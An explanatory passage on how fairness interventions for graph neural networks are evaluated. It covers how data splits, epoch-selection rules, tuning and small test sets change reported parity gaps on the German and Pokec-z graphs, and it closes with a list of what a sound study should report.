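On Pokec-z, the largest estimate is about 20 times the smallest. An intervention that ends at 2 points would look like a success in the benchmark but a failure in Merchant and Castillo's study. Results from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same procedure as well as the same dataset.

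Part of the difference between the studies comes from how they split the data. Merchant and Castillo object that the studies that introduced NIFTY and EDITS left some nodes out of their splits. In their own tests, they assigned every node to the training, validation or test set, with the same proportion of positive labels in each.

Training time matters too. A GNN passes through the training data hundreds of times, and its accuracy and fairness keep changing. Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY on the German graph and applied three common rules for choosing which pass, or epoch, to report:

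| Rule | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps among epochs above a set accuracy and AUC | 69.2% | 0.620 | 2.6 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2% | 0.648 | 8.2 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6% | 0.643 | 5.6 |

Changing only the rule changed the parity gap by a factor of three. The study that introduced NIFTY used the second rule for NIFTY and the third for FairGNN, so its comparison of the two methods partly reflects the difference in rules. Merchant and Castillo avoided this choice by always reporting the last epoch. Qian and colleagues propose considering only epochs whose validation accuracy, AUC and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) are within 5% to 10% of the best. They then pick the epoch with the smallest fairness gaps.

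Tuning can also favour an intervention over the unmodified model. Merchant and Castillo looked for settings with a high AUC and smaller gaps than the unmodified GNN. If a method has many settings, some will have a small gap by chance, and this search will tend to select them. A fair comparison would require tuning the unmodified GNN for a small gap as well, and choosing all settings on validation nodes. Merchant and Castillo do not say which nodes they used.

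### How large is the noise?

The German graph has 690 men and 310 women. A test set with 20% of the clients contains about 138 men and 62 women, so one more approval among the women changes the parity gap by 1.6 points. With GraphSAGE, PFR-AX reduced the gap from 4.45 to 2.76 points, which is equivalent to a different decision for about one woman per run.

The gap is also an absolute value, so chance differences do not average out to zero. Suppose a model truly approves 80% of both groups. If the test clients were independent, the measured difference would have a standard error of

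$$\sqrt{0.8\times0.2\,\Big(\frac{1}{138}+\frac{1}{62}\Big)}\approx 0.061$$

or 6.1 points. The average measured gap would then be about 5 points, even though the true gap is zero. With near-universal approval the noise would be smaller. Testing two methods on the same clients removes some of this noise from the comparison, but Merchant and Castillo do not report standard deviations, so readers cannot tell how much remains.

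Pokec-z has far more users, but the unmodified models' gaps were already below 1 point in this comparison, which left little to correct. Changes of a few tenths of a point hardly justified large losses in AUC.

### Fair predictions or hidden groups?

Merchant and Castillo did not train probes, so their results show whether predictions became fairer but not whether the groups became harder to separate. A parity gap of 0.50 percentage points implies only that the best probe's balanced accuracy is at least 0.5025, and it could be as high as 1.

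Surma and colleagues are among the few who compared several interventions and also trained probes. They tested three GNNs with adversarial training, projection, filters for each attribute and edge weighting based on Fairwalk. They also tested an adversary trained to infer the group from the model's predictions instead of its embeddings.

Filters and projection lowered accuracy considerably. The other methods achieved small fairness gaps, and Surma and colleagues consider adversarial training, edge weighting and the prediction-based adversary trained for parity the most effective. Combining methods sometimes helped: on the basketball network, edge weighting with adversarial training worked best for the GCN, and edge weighting with the prediction-based adversary worked best for GraphSAGE. That network has only 400 players, so these rankings may not hold on another graph.

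Their finding on separability is harder to interpret. They write that the probe's performance was consistent across models, datasets and fairness measures, but they give the results only in charts. Taken literally, this would mean that interventions made predictions fairer without making the groups much harder to identify. That is possible, because a model can change how it uses an embedding without removing group information from it. But the probes were simple, and the wording could be read in other ways.

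### What a sound test would report

A study that claims to make groups less separable would need to report more than an AUC and a parity gap:

- The balanced accuracy of several new probes, including nonlinear ones, on nodes they did not train on. The study should give these scores before and after the intervention, and separately for people with positive and negative outcomes.
- Approval, true positive and false positive rates for each group, alongside the accuracy of a model that approves everyone.
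- Results for a network that ignores the edges, for deleting the protected column, and for a post-processing rule that uses the model's scores.
- The full trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the strength of the intervention changes. A single setting can make either method in a comparison look better.
- The same splits, tuning effort and rule for choosing an epoch for every method, including the unmodified model, with all choices made on validation nodes.
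- The size of the smaller group in the test set, and the difference between methods on each of many random splits. If both groups have an approval rate of 80%, measuring the parity gap with a standard error of 1 point takes about 3,200 independent test people per group.
- At least one graph with edges that researchers did not derive from the features or labels, and on which a GNN clearly beats a network that ignores them.
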